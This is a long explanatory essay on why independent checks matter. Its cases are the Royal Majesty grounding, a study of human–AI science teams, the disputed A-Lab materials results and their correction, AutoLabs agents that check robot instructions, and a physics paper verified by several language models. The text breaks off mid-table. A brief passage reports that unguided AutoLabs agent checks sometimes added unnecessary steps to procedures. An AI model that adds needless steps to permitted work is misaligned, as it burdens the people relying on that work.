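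A procedure of this kind also gives a pilot who has doubts specific evidence to cite. ATSB's *Data input error involving a Boeing 737* describes a 2014 Qantas flight to Adelaide on which the monitoring pilot said during the approach that the airspeed was "wrong". The flying pilot judged it normal and continued. Qantas later required the monitoring pilot to compare the landing weight in the computer with the load sheet.

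### A science team without assigned checks

Research teams that use AI agents rarely have anything as definite as "landing weight checked". *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study published in November, followed a small scientific team that works with large biological datasets. The four participants had technical, scientific and computational roles. Between March and June 2026, the researchers held two group interviews and four individual ones, observed five working sessions, and collected some of the team's chats with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. An AI system proposed themes in the material, and a researcher checked them against the original data.

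The team had good methods for agreeing on what to do. It kept its notes, data definitions and earlier work in a shared repository that people and agents could use. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time, and the answers went into a written specification. Three people gave three different answers to one question, a disagreement that might otherwise have come out only after the agent had written the code.

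Handing over the results was harder. Checking often required specific expertise, so a single analysis by an agent could need several people to check it at different stages. Yet the code and analyses that team members passed on rarely made clear who had to verify what, or why. They showed what the agent had done but often left out the reasons, which the team had discussed around the screen and never recorded.

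This is modest evidence. The study did not count errors or missed checks, so it can't show that the unclear responsibilities led to any wrong results. Lindley and colleagues present their cases as illustrations and have not tested the framework they build on them. But a second team in the study, seven people in machine-learning research, described a related problem. As agents increased the team's output, the gap grew between what the team had made and what any one member understood.

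### What an assigned check could look like

Either pilot can read either dial, but a biologist on the science team may be unable to judge a statistical model. The team would therefore have to divide the checking by expertise and give each person something different to compare.

Suppose an agent analyses blood samples from 240 patients and reports that a treatment lowers the level of a protein by 18%. Before the analysis started, the team had assigned three checks to be finished before anyone presents the figure or builds on it. The data engineer counts the patients in the instrument's original records and compares the total with the agent's final table. The biologist compares the agent's values for a few control samples with the supplier's certified protein levels. The statistician recalculates the 18% from the original records, using the team's specification but none of the agent's code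 or cleaned data.

Each person should report the numbers they compared, for example "240 in the records, 233 in the table", so that colleagues can see that the check took place. The investigators of the Melbourne accident could not establish whether the silent checks had been done. If the numbers differ, nobody should change either until someone has found out why. The team may have had a good reason to exclude the seven patients, or the agent may have dropped them because of a formatting error.

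The agent can help organise this. It already questions the team before each analysis, so it could also ask who will check the result, against what and by when, and hold back the next step until the team has answered. But it shouldn't supply the figures for comparison. If the data engineer took the number of patients from the agent's summary, the check would have the same weakness as the two calculations in Milan.

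Lindley and colleagues recommend that software show who is responsible for verification and send requests to the people best placed to answer them. They warn that a written list of who can do what may go out of date. Assigning checks separately for each analysis would reduce that problem, but it takes time, and a team could hardly do it for everything its agents produce. It would make most sense at what they call consequential moments, when the team is about to rely on something uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others.

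Assigned checks also work best for errors that somebody has foreseen. An MD-80 crew has to get the same few speeds right on every flight, but a new analysis can go wrong in a way nobody on the team has seen before. The team then still depends on someone noticing an odd-looking number and having time to follow it up.

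## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: checks that shared one source

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a sandbank off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers believed it was about 17 nautical miles further east, in the marked lanes that lead to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship had been drifting off its route since shortly after leaving Bermuda the day before. Throughout that time, the autopilot compared two calculations of the ship's position, and the officers marked the position on a paper chart every hour. Neither check revealed the drift, because both depended on a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal.

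### From a loose cable to a sandbank

The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June. Its GPS receiver could fix the position to within about 100 metres. A second receiver, for Loran-C, used signals from radio stations on land and was less accurate so far from the American coast. Half an hour after departure, the navigator compared the two receivers' positions and found them within about a mile of each other, which was normal near Bermuda.

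At 12:52 the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but the investigators could not establish what had pulled it free. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:11. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its designers intended, and estimated the ship's position from the last satellite position, the gyrocompass heading and the speed log. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest.

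The receiver gave four signs of the change. It chirped for about a second, like a wristwatch. Its screen displayed DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, meaning that it had no satellite solution. A marker in the data it sent to the autopilot changed from valid to invalid. The receiver also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them during their watches.

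The autopilot ignored the invalid marker. Degani's book chapter *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* shows the messages in simplified form. Before the failure, each contained the word GPS, the time, the latitude, the longitude and the word "valid". Afterwards only the last word was different. The receiver and the autopilot came from different manufacturers, and the autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send empty fields, stop sending or repeat the same position. They had not programmed the autopilot to read the last word, so it treated the estimates as satellite positions. According to the NTSB, the industry's data standard gave the two companies no agreed way to signal that a receiver of this type was using dead reckoning.

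For the rest of the voyage, the autopilot steered by these estimates. The hourly marks on the chart followed the planned route because the officers copied them from the GPS screen. The ship ran aground at 22:25 on 10 June, about 34 hours after leaving Bermuda.

### Why the 200-metre comparison could not fail

The autopilot checked for bad positions by making its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounding a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent two months after the accident, explained that the two positions were virtually identical because both were calculated using the same compass and speed log.

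The autopilot also restarted its estimate from each GPS position that it accepted. Suppose that the last accepted position was G. Over the next interval, the compass and log record a movement m, while the wind and current add a further movement w. When the satellites are working, the new GPS position is close to G + m + w and the autopilot's estimate is G + m, so the difference is about w. After the cable came loose, the difference was

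(G + m) − (G + m) = 0

The ship still moved by w in each interval, but w no longer appeared in either calculation. By the end, the drift had added up to 17 miles, or about 31,500 metres, more than 150 times the alarm limit of 200 metres. Degani puts the drift at about half a mile an hour. At that rate, the ship would have drifted the first 200 metres in 13 minutes. A separate alarm for straying from the planned route didn't help, because the autopilot measured the distance from the route using the GPS position.

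The comparison could detect some errors. Until technicians moved the antenna in February 1995, parts of the ship sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes. The GPS position then jumped about, which the crew called "chopping", and this usually set off the alarm. The officers had therefore seen the alarm go off when GPS data was bad, but in those cases the position had jumped suddenly, whereas under dead reckoning it drifted slowly.

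### What could have revealed the drift

The Loran-C receiver was also connected to the autopilot, which could use only one receiver at a time. A 200-metre limit would have been too strict for comparing the two receivers' positions, which normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda, but a two-mile limit would have set off an alarm after about four hours of drift. After the grounding, the captain checked the Loran-C, and it correctly showed the ship at the place where it had run aground.

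The chief officer, who was on watch from 16:00 to 20:00, testified that he compared the receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's track, which was already some 14 miles off its route by 17:00. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

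A buoy called BA marked the southern entrance to the traffic lanes. At 18:45 the chief officer saw an object on the radar about seven miles away, exactly where the map on the radar screen showed BA. But the map took the ship's position from the GPS receiver. The object was probably another buoy, AR, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. The ship had drifted about the same distance in roughly the same direction, so AR would have appeared where the map showed BA. Glare from the setting sun kept the officer from identifying the buoy by eye. After dark he could have told the two apart by their lights, because BA flashed four times every 20 seconds and AR flashed every 2.5 seconds.

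The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but when the master telephoned to ask about it, he said that he had. He later testified that he had checked the GPS, which indicated that the ship was on its route, and thought that the radar might have missed the buoy. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallow water. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) points out in a letter to the cruise industry that the officer would have seen from the chart that the traffic lane had no water that shallow.

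The echo sounder, which measures the depth beneath the ship, depended on neither the GPS nor the compass. At sea the crew normally set its alarm to sound at 3 metres, but it was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres, which keeps it silent in port. At the usual setting, the alarm would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship was travelling at about 14 knots, so a warning that early would have given the officers about nine miles to stop or turn.

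The master visited the bridge repeatedly, but he checked the ship's progress on the chart and the radar map, both of which relied on the GPS receiver. When he asked about the buoys, he was seeking evidence that didn't depend on the receiver. The chief officer made an honest mistake in his answer, and the second officer told him something untrue.

### How much a second check is worth

Suppose that two checkers each miss an error with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p². If they tend to miss the same errors, the probability is higher, and the correlation r measures how much higher:

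r = (P(both miss) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the extra probability of missing an error together, beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the largest value this extra can take, because both checkers cannot miss an error more often than one of them does, and p − p² equals p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

For p = 0.1, both checkers miss 1% of errors when r = 0, 5.5% when r = 0.5, and 10% when r = 1.

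By the same formula, the second checker catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the errors the first one misses. With p = 0.1, this share falls from 90% at r = 0 to 45% at r = 0.5. Making the checkers more independent may therefore help more than making them more careful. If both checkers halve their miss rate to 5% while r stays at 0.5, about 2.6% of errors still get past both. If each keeps missing 10% but they become fully independent, only 1% of errors get past both.

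A less accurate checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, an independent second checker that misses 40% leaves 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% undetected, compared with 5.5% for a more accurate second checker whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. The officers treated Loran-C as a backup because it was less precise than GPS, but it could have exposed an error that the autopilot's far stricter comparison could not.

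The formula is limited because r depends on the kind of error. The autopilot's comparison was a good check on a GPS position that jumped, but it could not detect that the GPS had switched to dead reckoning. Someone judging the check by the ship's past GPS problems would have counted mostly jumps and concluded that it worked well. A laboratory that tests its reviewers by planting errors faces the same difficulty, so it should plant some in the data that all the reviewers use.

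### Why checkers miss the same errors

Shared data are the most obvious reason. The chart, the radar map and the autopilot all used the GPS receiver's output. After the cable failed, the receiver calculated that output from the same compass and log that the autopilot used for its own estimate. The cleaned table in the lake study was also a shared source. A script that fills gaps with estimates can cause a similar error if it stores them in the same column as the measurements without a label that later steps read.

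Checkers can also share a method. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver and autopilot both left wind and current out of their dead reckoning. A second compass and a second speed log would have helped the crew find a fault in either instrument, but the receiver and autopilot would still have missed the drift. Likewise, an analyst who went back to the lake's raw sensor log but again dropped every day with a failed reading would have found the same false warming.

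Shared expectations are harder to detect, because people may think they have reached a conclusion independently. The chief officer expected to see BA and accepted a radar target that fitted. At the change of watch he did not mention that he had been unable to identify it by eye, so the second officer had no reason to question the position he was given. The master's visits may have strengthened the officers' confidence, since he looked at the chart and corrected nothing. Johnson, Shea and Holloway argue in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents* that each crew member assumed the others were consulting different sources and so felt justified in using only the GPS. If they are right, having more people on the bridge made each of them less likely to check the GPS.

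Shared data, methods and expectations may also be why a panel of language models is worth fewer independent votes than its size suggests.

### Data that were available but hard to observe

*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) retells the voyage from the crew's side. It distinguishes available data from observable data, whose significance someone doing the job could work out at the time. One test of a display is whether it helps people see something they did not expect.

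The letters DR and SOL were available throughout the voyage, but they fail this test. They were about one-sixth the height of the position digits. The screen measured 7.5 by 9 centimetres and stood on a chart table behind a curtain. The digits looked the same as they did when the satellites were working, so an officer who went to the table to copy a position found one, as he expected.

The NTSB later dated the failure using an automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which recorded the ship's course from the GPS receiver. After the cable came loose, the logged course alternated between 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336°. This is striking to someone who already knows that the GPS had failed, but an officer on watch had no particular reason to study the log.

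Lützhöft and Dekker say much the same of Loran-C, arguing that it was almost impossible to grasp the difference between two sets of coordinates without plotting both. This is plausible for the first afternoon, when the receivers would have differed by only a mile or two, but less convincing for the last evening. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at longitude 69°24′ west, when the *Royal Majesty* was 16.5 miles from where its officers thought it was. If nearly all of that error was to the west, the GPS screen would have shown about 69°02′, because a minute of longitude there is roughly three-quarters of a mile. Nobody compared the two screens, but a navigator who did could hardly have overlooked a difference of 22 minutes, so the data were probably observable by then.

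### Over-reliance, hindsight and the duty to cross-check

The NTSB concluded that the officers had relied too much on the automation and had monitored the GPS inadequately throughout the voyage. It was especially critical of the second officer, who could have read the Loran-C, called the master, or switched the radar from its 6-mile range to 12 miles and seen Nantucket.

Lützhöft and Dekker object that a list of what people should have done does not explain what they did. An investigator who knows how the voyage ended can see the red lights, the missing buoy and the pale water as a series of warnings. The second officer came across them one at a time over about two hours, believing he was safely in the traffic lane, so the missing buoy looked like a minor radar problem. The shorter radar range hid the island, but using it was normal practice near the coast because it makes nearby dangers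 easier to see. The system had also served the crew reliably for more than three years. Lützhöft and Dekker assume that people generally act reasonably given their knowledge, goals and limited attention, and ask what made each action seem sensible at the time.

This is a better way to find out why competent officers missed the drift, and it helps a designer more than the word "over-reliance" does. But the complaint that accident reports chiefly blame people's lack of effort is only partly fair to this one. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB also cited the cruise line's failure to train its officers adequately and deficiencies in the bridge system's design and procedures. It listed weak international standards for training and for bridge systems as contributing factors. None of the officers had served on a ship with such a system before, and they had learned to use it on the job,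 without a formal course or a test. The investigators thought the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly fitted to the people who used it.

*A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003) draws the accident as a graph that links each event to the events without which it would not have happened, and does not choose between the crew and the equipment. It groups the officers' failed cross-checks, the setting of the depth alarm and the autopilot's failure to recognise the bad data under one heading, the failure to correct the error. The graph shows that several parts of the system could have prevented the grounding, but it does not show what each officer had a duty to do.

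Lützhöft and Dekker note that neither the master's written bridge procedures nor the company's circular on officers' duties mentioned cross-checking. This serious gap makes the company partly responsible for the failure to compare GPS with Loran-C. However, the bridge procedures, which the NTSB reprints, did tell officers to positively identify all relevant navigation marks, observe the echo sounder display, and notify the master at once if they did not sight a mark by the expected time.

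The second officer could have followed the last of these rules without suspecting that the ship was off course, simply by reporting that he had not seen a buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, saying the ship had passed BB may have meant that it had reached BB's position. He may well have thought of it that way, but the master had asked whether he had seen the buoy, and his answer removed the master's best chance of discovering the error. The officer remains accountable for that answer even if we can understand why he gave it, and the company remains accountable for the training it did not buy.

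The NTSB, whose job is to make transport safer rather than to punish anyone, recommended changes well beyond the officers' conduct. It wanted bridge systems to compare several independent position receivers, and alarms to continue until somebody silences them. The cruise line had already replaced the GPS receiver with one that stops sending a position when it loses its satellites, which should set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. Lützhöft and Dekker ask for displays that draw attention to changes and show how much difficulty the automation is having with its task.

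The investigators also called for failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They thought this would probably have revealed the weakness before the ship sailed. A simple trial might have revealed it too. When the investigators broke the antenna connection on a test bench, the receiver switched to dead reckoning within three seconds. If the crew had unplugged the antenna during a routine stretch of open sea, they could have discovered that the autopilot carried on without an alarm.

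## A robot laboratory's new materials: errors found after publication

The A-Lab is a laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test powders around the clock and machine-learning models choose what to try next. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. Chemists elsewhere soon argued that none of them was new. In January 2026 *Nature*, which had published the paper, issued a correction that lowered the count to 36 out of 57 and withdrew the claim of novelty. A wrongly identified powder causes no obvious failure, so the error lasts until somebody re-examines the evidence.

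### From a computed target to a reported success

The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes the whole process, which began with the Materials Project, a public database of compounds with calculated properties. The team picked compounds that were marked "theoretical", meaning they were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals, and that were predicted to be stable or very nearly so. Further filters left 146 candidates that should survive in air, and the team chose those whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

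A model trained on 33,343 published procedures then proposed up to five recipes for each target, mostly by adapting the recipe for a similar material. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, the closest match was a barium magnesium phosphate, so the model replaced the barium carbonate in that recipe with nickel oxide. A second model predicted the furnace temperature.

Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. A neural network compared the scan with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds made of the same elements. The software ran 100 variants of this network, took the most common answer, and used the share of variants that agreed with it as a measure of confidence. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, another program then adjusted the calculated pattern of the proposed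 compounds to match the scan as closely as possible and estimated how much of each compound the sample contained.

If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped. Otherwise a planning algorithm proposed new recipes based on which ingredients had reacted with each other in earlier attempts. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route that avoided two unhelpful intermediate compounds and reached a yield of 75%.

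People stepped in when the automated fit was poor. If they suspected that the atoms in the sample were arranged less regularly than in the target, they repeated the fit with a disordered version of the target's structure. They still counted a match as a success if the composition and basic crystal structure were the same.

### What X-ray diffraction can show

In a crystal, atoms form a repeating pattern. X-rays reflect from its layers, and the reflections reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy

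λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance after which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The positions of the peaks in a scan therefore give the distances in the crystal, while their heights depend on which atoms sit where. But the grains of a powder point in every direction, so the scan reduces a three-dimensional structure to a single curve. Different structures can produce the same curve.

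It is especially hard to tell which of two metals occupies which position. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions, while in a compositionally disordered one, the two metals are distributed at random over a regular pattern of positions. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51, so swapping them hardly changes the scan.

Magnesium and nickel are easier to tell apart. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses the target Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab team obtained only after regrinding and reheating the sample by hand. In the predicted ordered crystal, layers with both metals alternate with layers that contain magnesium but no nickel. This pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), which should produce a peak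 at about 21.1 degrees on the diffractometer's scale. The scan had no such peak, as expected if the metals are disordered, because every layer then has the same average mixture and the pattern repeats every 2.1 ångströms.

The other peaks reveal the composition. When magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form a mixed crystal, the repeat distance falls almost in proportion to the share of nickel, from 4.2140 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The structure file for the A-Lab sample gave 4.2031, so the share of nickel was about

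(4.2140 − 4.2031) ÷ (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

The sample had the intended composition, but it was a disordered mixed crystal of a kind chemists had studied for many years, not the predicted ordered compound.

### What the outside chemists found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the paper on X soon after it appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then invited him to work with her on a fuller analysis. They and their colleagues examined 43 compounds: the 41 in the paper's headline count and two the A-Lab team had made with manual help. They reconstructed the measurements from the published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data, and did not present their own fits as final.

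The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

- In 18 cases the fit was very poor, and often missed tall peaks altogether.
- In 24 cases the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and there was no evidence that the atoms in the sample were ordered.
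- In eight cases the structure used in the fit was not the predicted one.
- In three cases the ICSD already contained the compound.

The published fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious ones with a known barium tin oxide (44% of the sample), a known disordered version of the target (21%) and two leftover ingredients. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that distinguishes the ordered form from the disordered one should appear at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees and so could not have shown it.

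Disorder caused so much trouble because it affected both the choice of targets and the check on the products. The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, since standard calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one position. A known disordered compound can therefore have an ordered counterpart in the database that looks as if nobody has made it. For example, the ICSD already listed Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃, which has the same composition as the A-Lab's target MgTi₂NiO₆, but with nickel and magnesium sharing positions. The identification software then took its reference pattern for the target from the same ordered structure, whose pattern is almost indistinguishable from that of the disordered compound.

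The automated fit could not make up for this. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplement that they trained the fitting program to reduce a measure of misfit called R_wp:

R_wp = √[ Σ w(observed − calculated)² ÷ Σ w(observed)² ]

The sums include every point in the scan, and w gives more weight to the more precise points. A small missing peak may change this number no more than slightly wrong peak shapes do, even though that peak can determine whether the target is present. The training data were eight scans of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and the test data were three mixtures of two other compounds.

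The program also started from the compounds that the neural network had proposed. It could detect that they matched the scan badly, but it did not test whether a compound the network had not proposed would match better. The 100 variants of the network did not provide 100 independent checks, because they had all been trained on the same simulated patterns.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so none of the three was new. This does not prove that the other targets were absent from their samples. But a paper that announces new materials has to give evidence for them, and a scan is not evidence for a new compound if a known one explains it equally well.

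### The correction, and why 41 became 36

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave in December 2023. He defended the results but agreed that a human could do "a higher-quality refinement on these samples". VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. This evidence helps establish the samples' composition, but the dispute was largely about how the atoms were arranged.

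The formal correction appeared on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the original scans by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. The new analysis supported 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could produce similar patterns.

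The starting number is 40 because the authors removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the training data had included by mistake. This reduced the successes from 41 to 40 and the targets from 58 to 57. The 57 now consist of 36 successes, four inconclusive cases and 17 failures, so the success rate is 63% instead of the original 71%. (It is a coincidence that Leeman and colleagues also discuss 36 successes. Theirs include the two samples made with manual help and leave out the seven partial successes.)

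The authors also say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which said that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, to the best of the authors' knowledge. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets. The team originally reported making 38 of these 44, including the two that needed manual help, but only four of the other 13. Leeman and colleagues found the original evidence for all four inadequate. The A-Lab's record on materials that nobody had made before is therefore much weaker than its overall success rate suggests.

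The two groups still disagree about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partially disordered version of a target, because databases of calculated compounds cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues reject this, since disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

The manual reanalysis does not settle the dispute. It was a check for known compounds, other than the target, that could explain the scan. If a known disordered compound counts as a version of the target, as it does under the A-Lab's rule, the check cannot rule it out. The same powder can then be one of the 36 successes and also one of the known materials in the critics' count. The rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a requested composition, but it is too lenient for testing a prediction that a new compound exists, because the prediction was calculated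 for the ordered structure.

### Where each error arose and who caught it

| Error | Where it arose | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Known disordered compounds appeared as new ordered targets | Target list | Outside chemists, by comparing the targets with known crystals |
| One target was already in the training data | Target list | The authors acknowledged it in the 2026 correction |
| Fits missed peaks or overlooked known compounds | Automated identification and fit | Outside chemists, from the published graphs |
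| A disordered structure replaced the predicted one | Manual analysis of poor fits | Outside chemists, from the published structure files |
| "Novel" described compounds that others had reported | Wording of the paper | Outside chemists; the authors later changed the text |

The robots caused little of this, and people had considerable causal responsibility. They chose the database, defined success and wrote the title. They also substituted the disordered structures, a step that resembles the altered digit on the Emirates flight plan. A poor fit was evidence against the predicted structure, and changing the structure removed the disagreement without confirming the prediction. The team described this step in the paper and published the structure files, which allowed Leeman and colleagues to find the substitutions.

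The paper had passed peer review with these errors in it. Chemists who knew the literature on these compounds found them by asking whether something ordinary could explain each scan, though nobody had assigned them the job. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, see the episode as a sign that social media is becoming a place for peer review in real time. That fairly describes how the criticism began, but a less famous paper might not have attracted two specialists with months to spend on it. The original paper's authors remained accountable for its claims throughout, regardless of which program had done the fitting.

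### What newer laboratories check for themselves

*AutoLabs* (2025) describes a group of AI agents, developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, that turn a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Before the robot receives the instructions, a language model checks them against a list that includes units, timing and transfers between plates. The model can repeat this check several times.

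*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports tests on five experiments of increasing difficulty. Checks with specific guidance improved the procedures. Unguided checks were better at finding wrong amounts of chemicals, but sometimes added unnecessary steps, such as adding extra water. In the final version, the instructions for the first four experiments always loaded, which shows only that the robot could accept them. The robot could carry out two of the five experiments in full.

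An expert systems engineer who worked with the agents improved the results significantly but still missed some errors, including absent stirring commands and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the instructions were less accurate than when the system proceeded without their answers, so adding a person to the process does not necessarily add a useful check.

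These self-checks compare a plan with rules for good plans, so they would not have caught the A-Lab's main errors, which were in identifying its products. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample at the A-Lab halts the work and alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and try to fix it. These alerts would not catch a misidentified powder either, because it does not halt the work.

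A second kind of measurement is more likely to help. A referee's report in the *Peer Review File* for a paper on mobile laboratory robots describes workflows that use both nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectrometry. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows how the atoms in a molecule are connected, while mass spectrometry measures the masses of molecules and their fragments. An error that one technique misses may be obvious in the other's results.

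The X-ray pattern of one supposed A-Lab product, a calcium nickel phosphate, is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate. Chemical analysis could have tested whether the powder contained the right amount of calcium. But chemical analysis does not show which atoms sit where, and if the sample is a mixture, it gives only an average composition. Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Somebody still has to know which of these measurements a particular claim needs.

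The difficulty is that analysing samples takes experts' time. In 2023 the A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, and Scientific American now puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) reports that automating steps such as mixing, heating and filtering lets its researchers perform five to ten times more experiments than would be practical by hand. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robot laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample.

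Software could do part of this work. For each sample, it could search the literature for the same composition, fit both ordered and disordered structures, try the known compounds that the ingredients might form, and mark every peak still unexplained. Experts could then concentrate on the samples that someone wants to claim as new materials. For the 2023 paper, they would have had to examine 43 scans before publication.

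## A physics paper built on an idea from GPT-5: models as checkers

A reader who doubts a theoretical physics paper has to check its reasoning, because there is no sample to measure again. In 2025 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, had AI models do much of this checking for a paper whose main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5. Other models looked for errors, and *Physics Letters B* published the paper after peer review. Soon afterwards Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, found that the paper's central test detects a different property from the one Hsu was looking for.

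### Generate and verify

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes a method in which one copy of a model generates a step of the research and another copy, or a different model, verifies it. A short prompt describes the verifier as a world-class theoretical physicist and instructs it to review every equation and step of reasoning and list the problems. The first model then revises its work, and the cycle repeats.

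The idea for the paper came up by accident. Hsu explains in his podcast that he was testing models by asking about his own publications, including a 2014 paper on changes to the basic equation of quantum theory. GPT-5 summarised that paper correctly and offered to rework the problem in Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger's formulation of quantum field theory. Hsu agreed, and the reply contained the new paper's central equation. Kajuri points out in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu's question had already directed the model towards the quantum state of the whole field, for which this formulation is a natural choice. Kajuri, also a physicist, still thought the idea would have been impressive from a graduate student.

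Hsu worked mainly with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds of checking. He also showed the work to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which agreed with the results, and checked the equations himself. The journal's referee asked him to apply the new test to a recent theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran. GPT-5 did the calculation in seconds. Gemini and Qwen-Max disagreed with its answer at first but accepted it after several more rounds, and Hsu thought it was right.

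The method did help Hsu abandon one bad idea. GPT-5 had suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, a branch he did not know well. The verifiers never agreed on whether this would work. After studying the subject, Hsu concluded that it would not, because the modified theory probably breaks the axioms behind the theorems. He came to see lasting disagreement among models as a strong warning. He saw agreement as a somewhat weaker sign that a result is correct, and not a guarantee.

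### Can quantum theory be nonlinear?

In quantum theory, the state of a system changes according to Schrödinger's equation:

iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩

Here |ψ⟩ is the state, ħ is a constant, and H, the Hamiltonian, determines how the state changes. H does not depend on the state, so the equation is linear, meaning that the sum of any two solutions is also a solution. Most equations in physics are only approximately linear, and in the 1980s Steven Weinberg asked whether the same might be true of this one. He added terms in which H depends on the state.

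Such terms are hard to reconcile with relativity, which does not allow a single universal "now". Physicists can divide spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and the predictions must not depend on their choice. If two places x and y are so far apart that light cannot travel between them in the time available, moving the "now" forward a little at x and then at y must give the same state as doing it in the opposite order.

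Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, works out what this requires when the Hamiltonian at each place has an extra, state-dependent part N:

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

The square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operations in one order and applying them in the reverse order. The new term, δ_y N(x), measures how much the extra part at x changes when "now" moves forward at y, since that step changes the state and N depends on the state.

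Hsu tried the condition on three theories. In Weinberg's, the extra part at x depends on the average value of some quantity at x, and the condition holds as long as operations at distant places commute, meaning their order makes no difference. In the second, the extra part depends on averages at other places, and the condition fails. Hsu calculated that it also fails in Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, where the extra part depends only on past events that could have sent a signal to x. Hsu then argued that Weinberg's theory has a problem too, because state-dependent evolution would not keep distant operations commuting.

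### Oppenheim's objection

In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) compares each of Hsu's three theories with a linear counterpart. O and P are quantities measured at a place, ⟨O⟩ is the average value of O in the current state, and G limits the influence to the past.

| Hamiltonian | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
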